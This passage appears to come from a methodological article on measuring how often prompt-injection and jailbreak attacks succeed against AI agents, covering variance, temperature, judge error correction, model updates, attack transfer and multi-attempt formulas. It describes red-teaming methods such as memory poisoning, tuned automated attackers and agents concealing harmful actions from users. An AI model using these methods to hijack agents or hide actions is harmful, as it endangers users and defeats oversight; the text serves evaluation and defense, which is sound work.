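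Repeated attack tests are rarer. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) repeated six combinations of model and scenario type three times each, with another language model playing the attacker. The standard deviation of the attack success rate ranged from 0 to 11.5 points and averaged 7.1. These figures are much larger than the coding ones, but the tests also seem to be very small, since the reported means and standard deviations fit sets of ten and six scenarios, where one changed outcome moves the rate by 10 or 17 points. The paper attributes all of the variation to the attacking model, which is hard to establish from these results because the agent's own choices could vary too.

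Some attack tests give nearly the same results when repeated. In GitInject's tests of code-review agents, five identical runs almost always gave the same result. Wu and Lim ran their original attacks on Jev three times, with five calls per case in each run. In 506 of the 510 cases, Jev selected the attacker's action in the same share of calls in all three runs.

These results are compatible with the coding study. If scenario i has success probability p_i and the n scenarios are independent, the variance of a single run's attack success rate is

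(1/n²) × Σ p_i(1 − p_i)

The term p_i(1 − p_i) is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. Attacks that always work or never work therefore add nothing to the variance, and GitInject seems to have consisted almost entirely of those. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, by contrast, some attacks on MiniMax-M2.5 succeeded in 42% or 50% of runs, which puts the term at or near its maximum. If an attack works half the time, a tester who runs it five times has about a 94% chance of seeing anywhere from one to four successes.

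### Changes in the environment

The agent's surroundings can also change between runs. A live web page may load slowly or show different content, a search may return results in a different order, and files left over from one run may affect the next. To prevent that last problem, *I Think, Therefore I Attack* started each of its 1,200 runs in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the software environment. Simulated environments like AgentDojo's remove most of these differences but are less realistic.

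In some tests the user is also a language model, which may phrase its replies differently each time. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) varied the temperature of this simulated user and kept the agent's fixed. Over 1,575 trials at each setting, the overall attack success rate per attempt was 28.4% at temperature 0, 28.1% at 0.5 and 27.0% at 1. The change was larger in one group of scenarios, about leaks from a customer database, where the rate was 15 percentage points lower at temperature 1 than at 0.

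For indirect prompt injection, the most important consequence of a changed route may be that the agent never reads the attacker's text. The success probability of a run is the product of two others:

P(attack succeeds) = P(agent reads the text) × P(attack succeeds, given that the agent reads it)

If an agent opens the infected page in 60% of runs and obeys the attacker's note on it in half of those, the attack success rate is 30%. An update that only made the agent open the page less often could halve that rate without making the agent any better at resisting attacks.

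Testers can isolate an agent's resistance to injected text by replaying a recorded run up to the point where that text appears. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a test by the security company Gray Swan, with 85 recorded runs and attacker goals that an agent could complete in a single turn. Replaying removes the variation from earlier steps. But it also puts the tested model in the middle of a run that another model may have started, which can produce unexpected behavior, according to the report. The result estimates only how often attacks succeed once the agent has reached the injected text, so it isn't comparable with a rate from complete runs.

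### What temperature does to attack success

Temperature changes how often an agent chooses its most likely option, so its effect on the average attack success rate depends on how many scenarios have following the attack as that option and how many have resisting it. Studies of single attempts mostly find small effects with no consistent direction.

Monteuuis and colleagues tested four jailbreak methods on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Moving the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 changed the attack success rate by at most 18 points, and different attacks succeeded most often at different temperatures. They conclude that testers needn't report this temperature. That seems too lenient, because an 18-point difference would matter a great deal in a comparison between two models, even if it left the ranking of these attacks unchanged. The difference may be partly noise,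 though, because the evaluation set had only ten prompts.

Paeng measured how often a model included a target product in its top two recommendations after reading 40 documents about wireless earbuds. In some conditions, one of the documents contained an injection. Across three models and four conditions, the rates at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 differed by at most 8 percentage points. The largest gap, 40% versus 48% on Claude Haiku 4.5 with 100 trials each, could easily be due to chance. The models only made recommendations and did not call tools.

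*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) sent harmful requests directly to three small models. On Llama 3.1 8B, single attempts succeeded 16% of the time at temperature 0 and 12% at both 0.7 and 1.0. The rates for the other two models changed by a percentage point or less. Chouldechova and colleagues found a success rate of about 20% on two Llama 2 models across most sampling settings, with changes only at the highest temperatures. Although the average was stable, higher temperatures lowered the success probability for many prompts and raised it slightly above zero for others. These shifts greatly affect the chance of at least one success in k attempts, even though they hardly affect the average success rate of a single attempt.

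The evidence from agents points the same way but is thin. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* uses altered images to steer which item a computer-using agent selects. It tested five temperatures from 0 to 1. The attack's effect did not depend on temperature for three of four models, and it declined slightly at higher temperatures for the fourth, EvoCUA. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) tested attacks that plant false instructions in an agent's memory. They succeeded at or near 100% of the time on all three models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0, but success rates that high leave little room to see an effect of temperature. One of the three models was GPT-5 mini, and if OpenAI's interface was already rejecting non-default temperatures for it, it isn't clear what the test varied for that model.

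Temperature can matter more for an agent's ability to do its job. In the simpler scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the coding tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at 0. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise by government institutes, one model did best at temperatures of 0.85 to 1.0 and another at 0.55. An agent that becomes less capable might also fail at more of the attacker's tasks, which would look like better security.

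### When the judge is wrong

In the usual statistical terms, the share of real successes that a judge catches is its true positive rate, TPR, and the share of failures that it wrongly counts is its false positive rate, FPR. If the true attack success rate is a, real successes make up a share a of the runs and failures the other 1 − a, so

expected measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The example by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which two equally vulnerable systems received measured rates of 46% and 60%, works out as follows.

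| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, a | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy of the judge | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Real successes counted, TPR × a | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Failures counted, FPR × (1 − a) | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Expected measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge misses more successful attacks on A and counts more failed attacks as successes on B, so B's measured success rate is higher even though the true rates are the same. More runs would only make the tester more confident in this false difference.

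Judges treat systems differently in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two kinds of judge often mistook a particular safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this error with other models. They also cite evidence that language models favor their own outputs when acting as judges.

### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the equation for a gives the correction

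a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50, and for system B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges and estimates the judge's two error rates from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have also labeled. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction works only if TPR is greater than FPR, which means the judge has to do better than random guessing.

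*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected rate also becomes unstable when the judge is only slightly better than guessing. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes 1.7 points when that difference is 0.6, and 5 points when it is 0.2. This instability could be common in security tests. According to Monteuuis and colleagues, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges of adversarial attacks performed on average only slightly better than a coin flip.

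False positives matter especially when attack success rates are low, as they often are with recent agents. Suppose a judge with a TPR of 0.90 labels 3% of attacks as successful. The corrected success rate is about 2.2% if the FPR is 1%, 1.1% if it is 2%, and zero if it is 3%. A calibration set with 100 failed attacks is too small to distinguish these cases reliably.

No formula can recover successful attacks if the judge misses all of them. When the measured rate is zero, the correction gives zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that checked the conversations of commercial transaction agents for defects, not attacks. The model caught only about a fifth of the known defect types. In one batch it reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23.

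The two error rates also have to come from outputs like the ones under test. Rates measured on one model's outputs apply to another's only if the judge errs equally on both, and in the example of systems A and B it doesn't. A simpler method is to have people label a random sample of each system's outputs, then subtract the judge's average error on that sample from its result on the full test. If the judge counts 60% of the sample as successes, people count 50%, and the judge counts 58% on the full test, the adjusted estimate is 48%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a refined version, PPI++, which scales the adjustment to reduce the estimate's variance.

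### Asking the same judge ten times

A language model used as a judge also samples its tokens, so it may return different verdicts on the same output. Monteuuis and colleagues examined this with two versions of Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or harmful. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge classified the output as harmful a set number of times in a row.

Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one made a very large difference when the judge ran at temperature 1, but none at temperature 0, where its verdict never changed. With ten required, the success rate of Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several turns of conversation, was 32% at temperature 1 and 86% at temperature 0.

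Most of that fall could come from the rule itself, even if the judge misses a harmful response only one time in ten. If its verdicts are independent, such a judge would label a harmful response correctly ten times in a row only 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. Applying this to the 86% of responses that the judge called harmful at temperature 0 gives a rate of 30%, close to the 32% in the experiment.

The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. The abstract describes published attack success rates as systematically inflated, and the introduction says that raising the judge's temperature "inflates" the rate from a single verdict by up to 54 points. But the results section says that raising the temperature "collapses" the rate by 15 to 54 points, and the Crescendo figures support this second description. The paper is also unclear about the size of the test, which is ten prompts in the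 results section and 1,000 in an appendix. The rates quoted in the text are all even percentages, as they would be with 50 attempts (ten prompts with five random seeds each).

The experiment shows that testers should report the judge's temperature and how they combine its verdicts, but not that ten harmful verdicts in a row is the right standard. If a judge recognizes a harmful response 90% of the time, a majority vote over nine independent verdicts would recognize it more than 99.9% of the time. Neither voting nor a temperature of 0 helps if the judge consistently misclassifies a certain kind of output.

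### What programmatic checks miss

A program that compares the calendar before and after the run avoids these problems almost completely. It returns the same verdict on the same final state, and an agent's persuasive explanation can't influence it. Such checks work best when the attacker's goal is a specific, visible change, like a payment to a particular account.

They work less well when the rule only approximates the harm. In his tests of tool-calling agents, Rashidi counted an attack as successful if a chosen piece of text appeared in the details of any "action" tool call, such as sending email or searching the web. An agent that quoted the suspicious text in an email warning its user would count as hijacked, while one that carried out the harmful action with slightly different details would not.

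A strict definition of success can leave out partial harm, whether a program or a person applies it. Human reviewers scored the runs in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, and for one task they counted a success only if the agent committed the attacker's malicious code and pushed it to an internal repository. An agent that wrote the code but hit an error before pushing it got the same score as one that ignored the attack.

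*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it from the user. Participants made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 met both conditions. An attempt could therefore count as a failure if the agent leaked private data but then told the user. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* recorded separately how often the attack worked and how often the agent alerted the user.

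## What changes when the model version changes

Developers replace their models often. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, and by mid-November it had also released Claude Sonnet 5, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. An attack success rate is measured on one dated model in one stated configuration, and it may be a very poor guide to how vulnerable the next version is.

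The rate can change after an update because the model got better or worse at resisting attacks, but three other changes can also affect it.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Scenarios and type of configuration | In browser tests in July 2026, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5. |
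| The configuration | Weights and scenarios | In coding tests, 0.45% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 9.70% against Fable 5. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 passed almost every request to an older model. |
| The test | Weights and configuration | Repairing faults in AgentDojo raised GPT-4o's utility under attack by about 11 points. |
| The model that the attacks were tuned to | Weights, configuration and environment | Against the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest old attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. |

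In terms of p(s, w, v, c), changing the weights alters v, changing the configuration alters c, repairing or extending the test usually alters s, and using newly tuned attacks alters w. One update can alter all four.

A new model version usually changes more than the weights. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the system prompts of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and finds different rules for lists and formatting. Companies that build their own agents may also have to revise their agents' instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that the model behaves differently from earlier ones and discusses instructions written for those models.

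### Old attacks on a new model

CAISI demonstrated the problem in January 2025 with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released three months earlier. This version resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. In AgentDojo's Workspace environment, the strongest of these attacks succeeded only 11% of the time.

Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for the upgraded model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks and tested them on the rest, so the attacks could not succeed just by fitting the quirks of particular requests. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, although nobody had designed them for those environments.

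A little notation shows why reused attacks favor the new model. Let R(w, v) be the attack success rate of wording w against version v, averaged over the scenarios, and let w_old be the most effective wording against the old version. A tester who uses w_old on both versions measures an improvement of

R(w_old, old) − R(w_old, new)

For an attacker who looks for the best wording against each version, the improvement is

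R(w_old, old) − max over w of R(w, new)

The first quantity is always at least as large as the second, because the wordings in the maximum include w_old. In CAISI's test the two differ by at least 70 points. Even if the strongest attack on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had succeeded every time, that version's worst case would have been at most 19 points worse than the upgraded model's. CAISI does not report results for the new attacks on the older version, so it is unknown whether the upgrade improved the worst case.

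### The tests of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) covers coding, computer use (where the agent operates a graphical interface) and browser use. For coding and computer use, the attacks came from Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search and reinforcement learning, with some human input. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. For browser use, professional testers supplied the attacks, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments.

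Anthropic ran each test with and without safeguards. The safeguards for coding and computer use were probes, which inspect tool results and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The safeguard for browser use was "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. The rates below are shares of attempts. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

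| Model | Coding | Coding with probes | Computer use | Computer use with probes | Browser | Browser with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, no thinking | 17.44% | 4.11% | 6.21% | 3.75% | 17.8% | 0.08% |
| Opus 4.8, thinking | 7.03% | 2.09% | 7.14% | 5.11% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5, thinking | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.82% | 0.46% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.31% | 0.09% | 2.25% | 1.46% | 0.93% | 0% |
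| Opus 5, thinking | 0.56% | 0.18% | 0.54% | 0.25% | 3.70% | 0% |

Opus 5 resisted attacks far better than Opus 4.8 in all three settings. But a newer or more capable model isn't always safer. Mythos 5 was more capable than Sonnet 5 and came out in the same month, yet in browser use attacks succeeded about 30 times as often against it. In June, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an external prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Someone who chose a browser agent based on that result would have badly misjudged how the model behaves without safeguards.

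Counting scenarios instead of attempts changes some of these comparisons. In browser use, attacks succeeded four times as often per attempt against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5, but at least one attack succeeded in 11 environments for Opus 5 and in 9 for Sonnet 5. Opus 5's rate per attempt was higher mostly because successful attacks on it worked more reliably when repeated.

Thinking had no consistent effect on Opus 4.8. It cut the rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03%, raised it in browser use from 17.8% to 31.5%, and made little difference in computer use. A tester who compared the two modes only in coding would have recommended the worse one for browsing. There is some doubt about the browser figures, however, because those tests ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product where thinking can't be turned off, according to Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. It isn't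 clear what setting produced the July results labeled "without thinking".

The safeguards made much more difference in browser use than in computer use. In browser use, auto mode reduced Opus 4.8's attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts, so replacing it with Opus 5 while auto mode was on removed only one success. In computer use, probes lowered Opus 4.8's rate only from 7.14% to 5.11%, so changing the model mattered a great deal. Neither browser column applies to Claude Cowork with auto mode off, because the product always runs the probes and Anthropic disabled them for the test without safeguards.

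### Why a transferred attacker can flatter a new model

The July card lists all of these tests under the heading of adaptive attackers, but the coding attacker had not adapted to Opus 5. Gray Swan trained it on the 40 scenarios against earlier models, then used it on the newest ones. Anthropic does not name the earlier models. If they included Opus 4.8 or a close relative, the attacks were tuned to Opus 4.8's weaknesses rather than Opus 5's, which could explain part of the fall from 7.03% to 0.56%.

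The test is also biased in the opposite direction, because the attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on and had 200 attempts at each, which is more help than most real attackers get. The two biases may not cancel out, and only the mismatch affects old and new models differently.

The browser attacks have a similar history. According to Anthropic, testers generated the attacks in the September browser evaluation against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. If the July attacks were generated the same way, that might help explain why they worked so well on Opus 4.8, the next version in the same line. It would not explain the 29.7% for Mythos 5 unless that model shares the same weakness.

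The success rate of attacks transferred from an older model version is still useful, because many criminals will try last month's attacks on this month's model. It estimates how often those attacks will succeed, but not how often an attacker who has studied the new model will succeed.

### The same models two months later

In the September card, Anthropic published new results for several of the models from July. Many of the rates had changed, even though the weights were the same.

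Some of the July figures for the Claude 5 models in coding and computer use were mislabeled, because Gray Swan had recorded runs as "without thinking" when the models were thinking. Anthropic had changed its API so that thinking was on unless a request turned it off, and Gray Swan's test left the setting out. For Opus 5 in computer use, the July rates were 0.54% with thinking and 0.39% supposedly without it, but both measured much the same configuration. The corrected rate without thinking is 3.57%.

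In September Anthropic also tested the models with fallback for the first time. Fable and Mythos are one underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains for the current versions. When a classifier in Fable detects a request that might involve hacking, it can pass the request to Opus 4.8, which answers instead. If f is the share of requests that fall back, the overall rate is

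f × (rate on the fallback model) + (1 − f) × (rate on the new model)

In the coding test, 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 went to Opus 4.8, where attacks succeeded 9.77% of the time. No attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The formula gives an overall rate of 0.95 × 9.77% + 0.05 × 0% = 9.3%, close to the measured 9.26%. Sending requests to Opus 4.8 was a safeguard against misuse by users, but it made the product easier for outsiders to hijack.

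No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered, but the classifier chose those requests, so this result does not show that the model would resist the other 95%. On Gray Swan's external benchmark, attacks succeeded about equally often in runs that fell back (0.06%) and runs that did not (0.07%).

Gray Swan had meanwhile built a stronger version of Shade by training it for longer and on more diverse attacks. These are the rates per attempt in coding, with thinking on.

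| Model | July, earlier attacker | September, earlier attacker | September, stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Mythos 5 (July), Fable 5 (September) | 0.45% | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | not tested | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

In July, Anthropic described Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 as having similarly low attack success rates. Against the stronger attacker, the rates for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are more than 70 points apart. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 also switched order, with Opus 5's rate much lower than Fable 5.1's against the earlier attacker and much higher against the stronger one. This doesn't show whether Fable 5.1's own weights are more or less robust than its overall rate suggests, because every successful attack on it again came through Opus 4.8.

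Anthropic calls the new test a useful stress test, not an estimate of real-world risk, because the attacker again trained on the 40 scenarios used for testing. That objection is reasonable, and CAISI's held-out tasks avoid it, but it applies equally to the earlier attacker, whose low rates Anthropic had presented as a substantial improvement. It is also unclear how much of the increase came from longer training and how much from attacks better suited to the newer models, because Anthropic does not specify which models the stronger attacker trained against.

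In the browser tests, by contrast, Opus 5's rate fell from 3.70% to 2.09% and Sonnet 5's fell from 0.93% to 0.28%. Mythos 5's rate was 29.7% in July, and Fable 5's was 6.04% in September. No model had received new weights, but Anthropic had replaced the 129 environments with a set of 110 and turned on fallback, and either change could have lowered the rates. With auto mode, only one attack succeeded across all the models in September, and it came after Fable 5 had fallen back to Opus 4.8.

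### Which attacks carry over to other models

The competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* provides the best evidence on transfer. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes. They saw the conversation up to the point where their text would appear and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The interface hid the models' names so that participants wouldn't single out a famous one.

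Attempts succeeded at rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack worked in 13 of the 37 main scenarios for Opus 4.5 and in all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rates are unusual in counting every attack participants tried, including those they chose not to submit for judging after reading the agent's response. Across all models, about 3% of tries succeeded, compared with about 13% of the 67,634 submissions. The rates also apply to a particular configuration, because the organizers turned thinking off for most of the models.

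After the competition, the researchers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks found on robust models tended to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, none succeeded on Opus 4.5 and 1% did on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

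The paper suggests that attacks that succeed on robust models exploit deeper weaknesses in how language models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that robust models stop weak attacks, so the ones that get through are stronger on average and would work better on any model. Both explanations could be true. The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern, because there were only 44 attacks and participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which would exaggerate transfer.

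Many attacks didn't work reliably even on the model they had originally fooled. At least half of the attacks that had worked on the Claude and GPT models worked again when rerun on the same model, about the same share as for some of the weaker models. If an attack worked once on the old version and fails once on the new one, that is poor evidence of progress, because a second try on the old version might have failed too.

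The selected attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which took no part in the competition. Some of this improvement is probably real, but the comparison is biased against the older model because some of the attacks were chosen because they had worked on it. The researchers took at most nine attacks per model in each of 41 scenarios, so at most 369 of the 2,679 attacks were chosen for working on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those had worked on the older model and none on the newer one, they would account for only 14 of the 29 percentage points between the two. Attacks chosen for working on other models of the same generation might also work better on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would explain more of the difference.

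Gray Swan later built a benchmark from attacks like these. Anthropic now leaves out of its comparisons any model that participants attacked in the underlying competitions. This removes the most obvious unfairness, but it also removes the older versions needed to tell whether a product line is improving.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses the same asymmetry and calls security evaluation a continuously moving target. Because of this asymmetry, if a new version is more robust than the old one, attacks developed on the old version will mostly fail against it, even if it has serious weaknesses. Attacks developed on the new version are informative about both versions.

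### When a benchmark wears out

Attack sets lose their value as models improve. Until 2026, Anthropic reported results on Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark from Gray Swan. It announced ART's retirement with Sonnet 5 in June and assessed that model partly on a new benchmark. Anthropic explained in July that it had retired ART because of saturation. Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish one from the next.

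Saturation can occur because developers have trained their models against similar attacks, so it doesn't show that agents have become secure. The competition's organizers gave each company the attacks on its own models to support research on robustness, which is a sensible way to fix known weaknesses. But if a company trains on such attacks, a later model's low attack success rate on them partly measures whether it learned those examples.

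The replacement is Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which covers more realistic scenarios and adds computer use. Results from before and after the switch can't be compared directly because the two benchmarks use different attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that single attacks from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5. On the first version of IPI, single attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Opus 5. The roughly twentyfold drop from 4.7% to 0.2% in eight months therefore doesn't measure how much the models improved.

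IPI also changed between July and September, growing from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The rate at which attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, but Anthropic also introduced fallback in September, so the changes to the test may not be the only cause. The competition's organizers plan to update their attacks every quarter, which keeps the test relevant but will often make new results hard to compare with earlier ones.

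When a test changes, testers can link the old and new results by running both versions on the same models for at least one release. Anthropic did this in September when it reported results for both versions of the coding attacker. The overlap shows how much changing the test affected the results for those models, but it doesn't give a conversion factor for others. The stronger attacker multiplied the rate by about 6 for Fable 5.1, 34 for Opus 5 and 65 for Sonnet 5.

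### How to test an update

A regression test is one that programmers repeat after every change to check that they haven't broken something that used to work. A security regression test for an agent compares the old and new versions directly.

The tester first pins both versions by requesting a specific dated model, not a name that always points to the latest one, and recording the system prompt, tools and safeguards. The request should state every setting that affects behavior, since Gray Swan's labeling error came from relying on a default. The log should also record which model answered each request. Without that record, nobody could have discovered that the coding test of Fable 5.1 mostly tested Opus 4.8.

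Testers then run both versions on the same scenarios, with the same wordings, judge and number of runs, in the same period. They need to run the old version again even if a figure for it has been published. Sonnet 5's coding and computer-use results with thinking are the same in Anthropic's July and September cards, down to the number of scenarios breached, which suggests that Anthropic reused the July results. If so, the results can't show whether anything else in the test had changed. Using the same scenarios for both versions also allows paired statistics, which need fewer runs to detect a difference.

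If the configuration has to change along with the model, testing both models with both configurations separates the two effects. If one of the four combinations is impossible, for example because the new model no longer accepts a setting, the result describes the update as a whole rather than the model alone.

Testers need to supplement the fixed attacks with a set developed specifically for the new version. To keep the comparison fair, they should spend the same effort developing attacks against each version and try them on scenarios they didn't use for development. The following attack success rates per attempt are invented.

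| Attacks developed against | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| The old version | 40% | 6% |
| The new version | 35% | 30% |

With only the old attacks, the update appears to cut the attack success rate from 40% to 6%. When each version is tested with attacks developed for it, the rate falls from 40% to 30%. The update protects well against recycled attacks but helps much less against an attacker who studies the new version.

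The old attacks are still worth running after they stop separating good models from better ones, because they take little effort to repeat and a known attack that starts working again is a clear warning. However, the main reported figure shouldn't come from them.

Testers should also compare the versions scenario by scenario, because the average can improve while new weaknesses appear. Suppose attacks succeed in 20 of 100 scenarios on the old version and 12 on the new one, but 5 of those 12 are scenarios that the old version handled safely. A company whose agent makes payments might reject the update, despite the lower overall rate, if one of those five involves sending money to a stranger. Repeated runs can show whether such a change is real or due to chance. Testers should also run each version on the user tasks with no attack present, to see whether the new version has become less capable.

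A company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, the tools or a safeguard, including a safeguard meant for some other risk. It should run the test before the provider withdraws the old model version, because after that nobody can run both versions side by side.

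## From one attempt to many attempts

An attacker who fails once can often try again, for example by sending another email, so the attack success rate per attempt doesn't show how likely the attacker is to succeed eventually. A formula converts this rate into success within k attempts, the probability that at least one of k attempts on a scenario succeeds. The formula works for a single scenario, but applying it to the average rate over many scenarios usually overstates the danger.

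### Two agents with the same average

Suppose each attempt on a scenario succeeds with probability p, regardless of how earlier attempts went. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, because the probabilities of independent events multiply. Therefore

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.05, an attacker succeeds 5% of the time with one attempt, 40% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

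Two hypothetical agents both have an average attack success rate of 5% per attempt. On agent A, each attempt has a 5% chance of success in every scenario, so at least one of ten attempts succeeds in about 40% of scenarios. On agent B, each attempt has a 50% chance in a tenth of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. Ten attempts are almost always enough in the vulnerable scenarios, so the attacker succeeds in about 10% of scenarios, and more attempts cannot raise that above 10%.

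A tester who puts the average rate into the formula gets 40% for both agents. In general, if p_s is the probability for scenario s and p̄ is the average,

average over s of [1 − (1 − p_s)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^k

For two or more attempts, the two sides are equal only when every scenario has the same p. An attacker needs just one success per scenario, so repeated successes in a weak scenario raise the average rate without increasing the number of scenarios compromised. The right-hand side is an upper limit only if p stays the same across attempts. An attacker who learns from earlier failures can exceed it.

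### The formula against published results

Tests that report both kinds of rate show how much real scenarios differ. The CAISI figures are for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The others come from Anthropic's July system card and were measured with thinking on and, for the Claude models, without added safeguards.

| Test and model | What one attempt was | Attempts per scenario | Rate per attempt | Formula predicts | Measured |
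|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The same attack again | 25 | 57% | almost 100% | 80% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol | A stored attack | 15 | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 4.8 | A stored attack | 15 | 0.5% | 7% | 5.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 5 | A stored attack | 15 | 0.2% | 3% | 2.0% |
| Coding, Opus 5 | An attack by an automated attacker | 200 | 0.56% | 67% | 33% (13 of 40) |
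| Computer use, Opus 5 | An attack by an automated attacker | 200 | 0.54% | 66% | 7% (1 of 14) |
| Browser, Opus 5 | An attack by a professional tester | 10 | 3.70% | 31% | 9% (11 of 129) |
| Browser, Sonnet 5 | An attack by a professional tester | 10 | 0.93% | 9% | 7% (9 of 129) |

The formula's prediction is too high in every row. If every case in the CAISI test had a 57% chance of success, fewer than one in a billion would withstand 25 attempts, but about a fifth did. Even a case with p = 0.1 would withstand 25 attempts only 7% of the time, so most of the survivors probably had a p well below 0.1. The rise from 57% to 80% is still serious, because a single run would have recorded many vulnerable cases as safe.

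On the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic reports the probability that an attacker finds a successful attack within a given number of attempts. The benchmark stores about 40 attacks per scenario, so the attempts are presumably different texts rather than repeats of one. The gap between the predicted and reported probabilities is large for GPT-5.6 Sol but may be small for Opus 5, because a single-attempt rate that rounds to 0.2% gives a prediction anywhere from 2.2% to 3.7%.

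Opus 5's result on the computer-use test comes closest to agent B. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked. All 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios failed. Sonnet 5's result on the browser test is closer to agent A, with 12 successes spread over nine environments.

### Repeating a wording or trying a new one

An attacker's chance of success depends on what changes between attempts as well as on the number of attempts. Suppose that in one scenario an attacker has ten wordings, one that always works and nine that never do. An attacker who picks one wording at random and uses it ten times has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. Picking at random again before each attempt raises this chance to 65%, and trying each wording once guarantees success.

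Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, gives a formula that separates the two kinds of repetition. If the attacker draws N wordings at random and runs each one M times, success is

average over s of {1 − [average over w of (1 − p(s, w))^M]^N}

For a fixed total of N × M attempts, trying new wordings does at least as well on average as repeating old ones. Repeating can still be worthwhile if it takes less computing power than drawing a new wording, and Biroli finds cases where running each wording more than once is more efficient.

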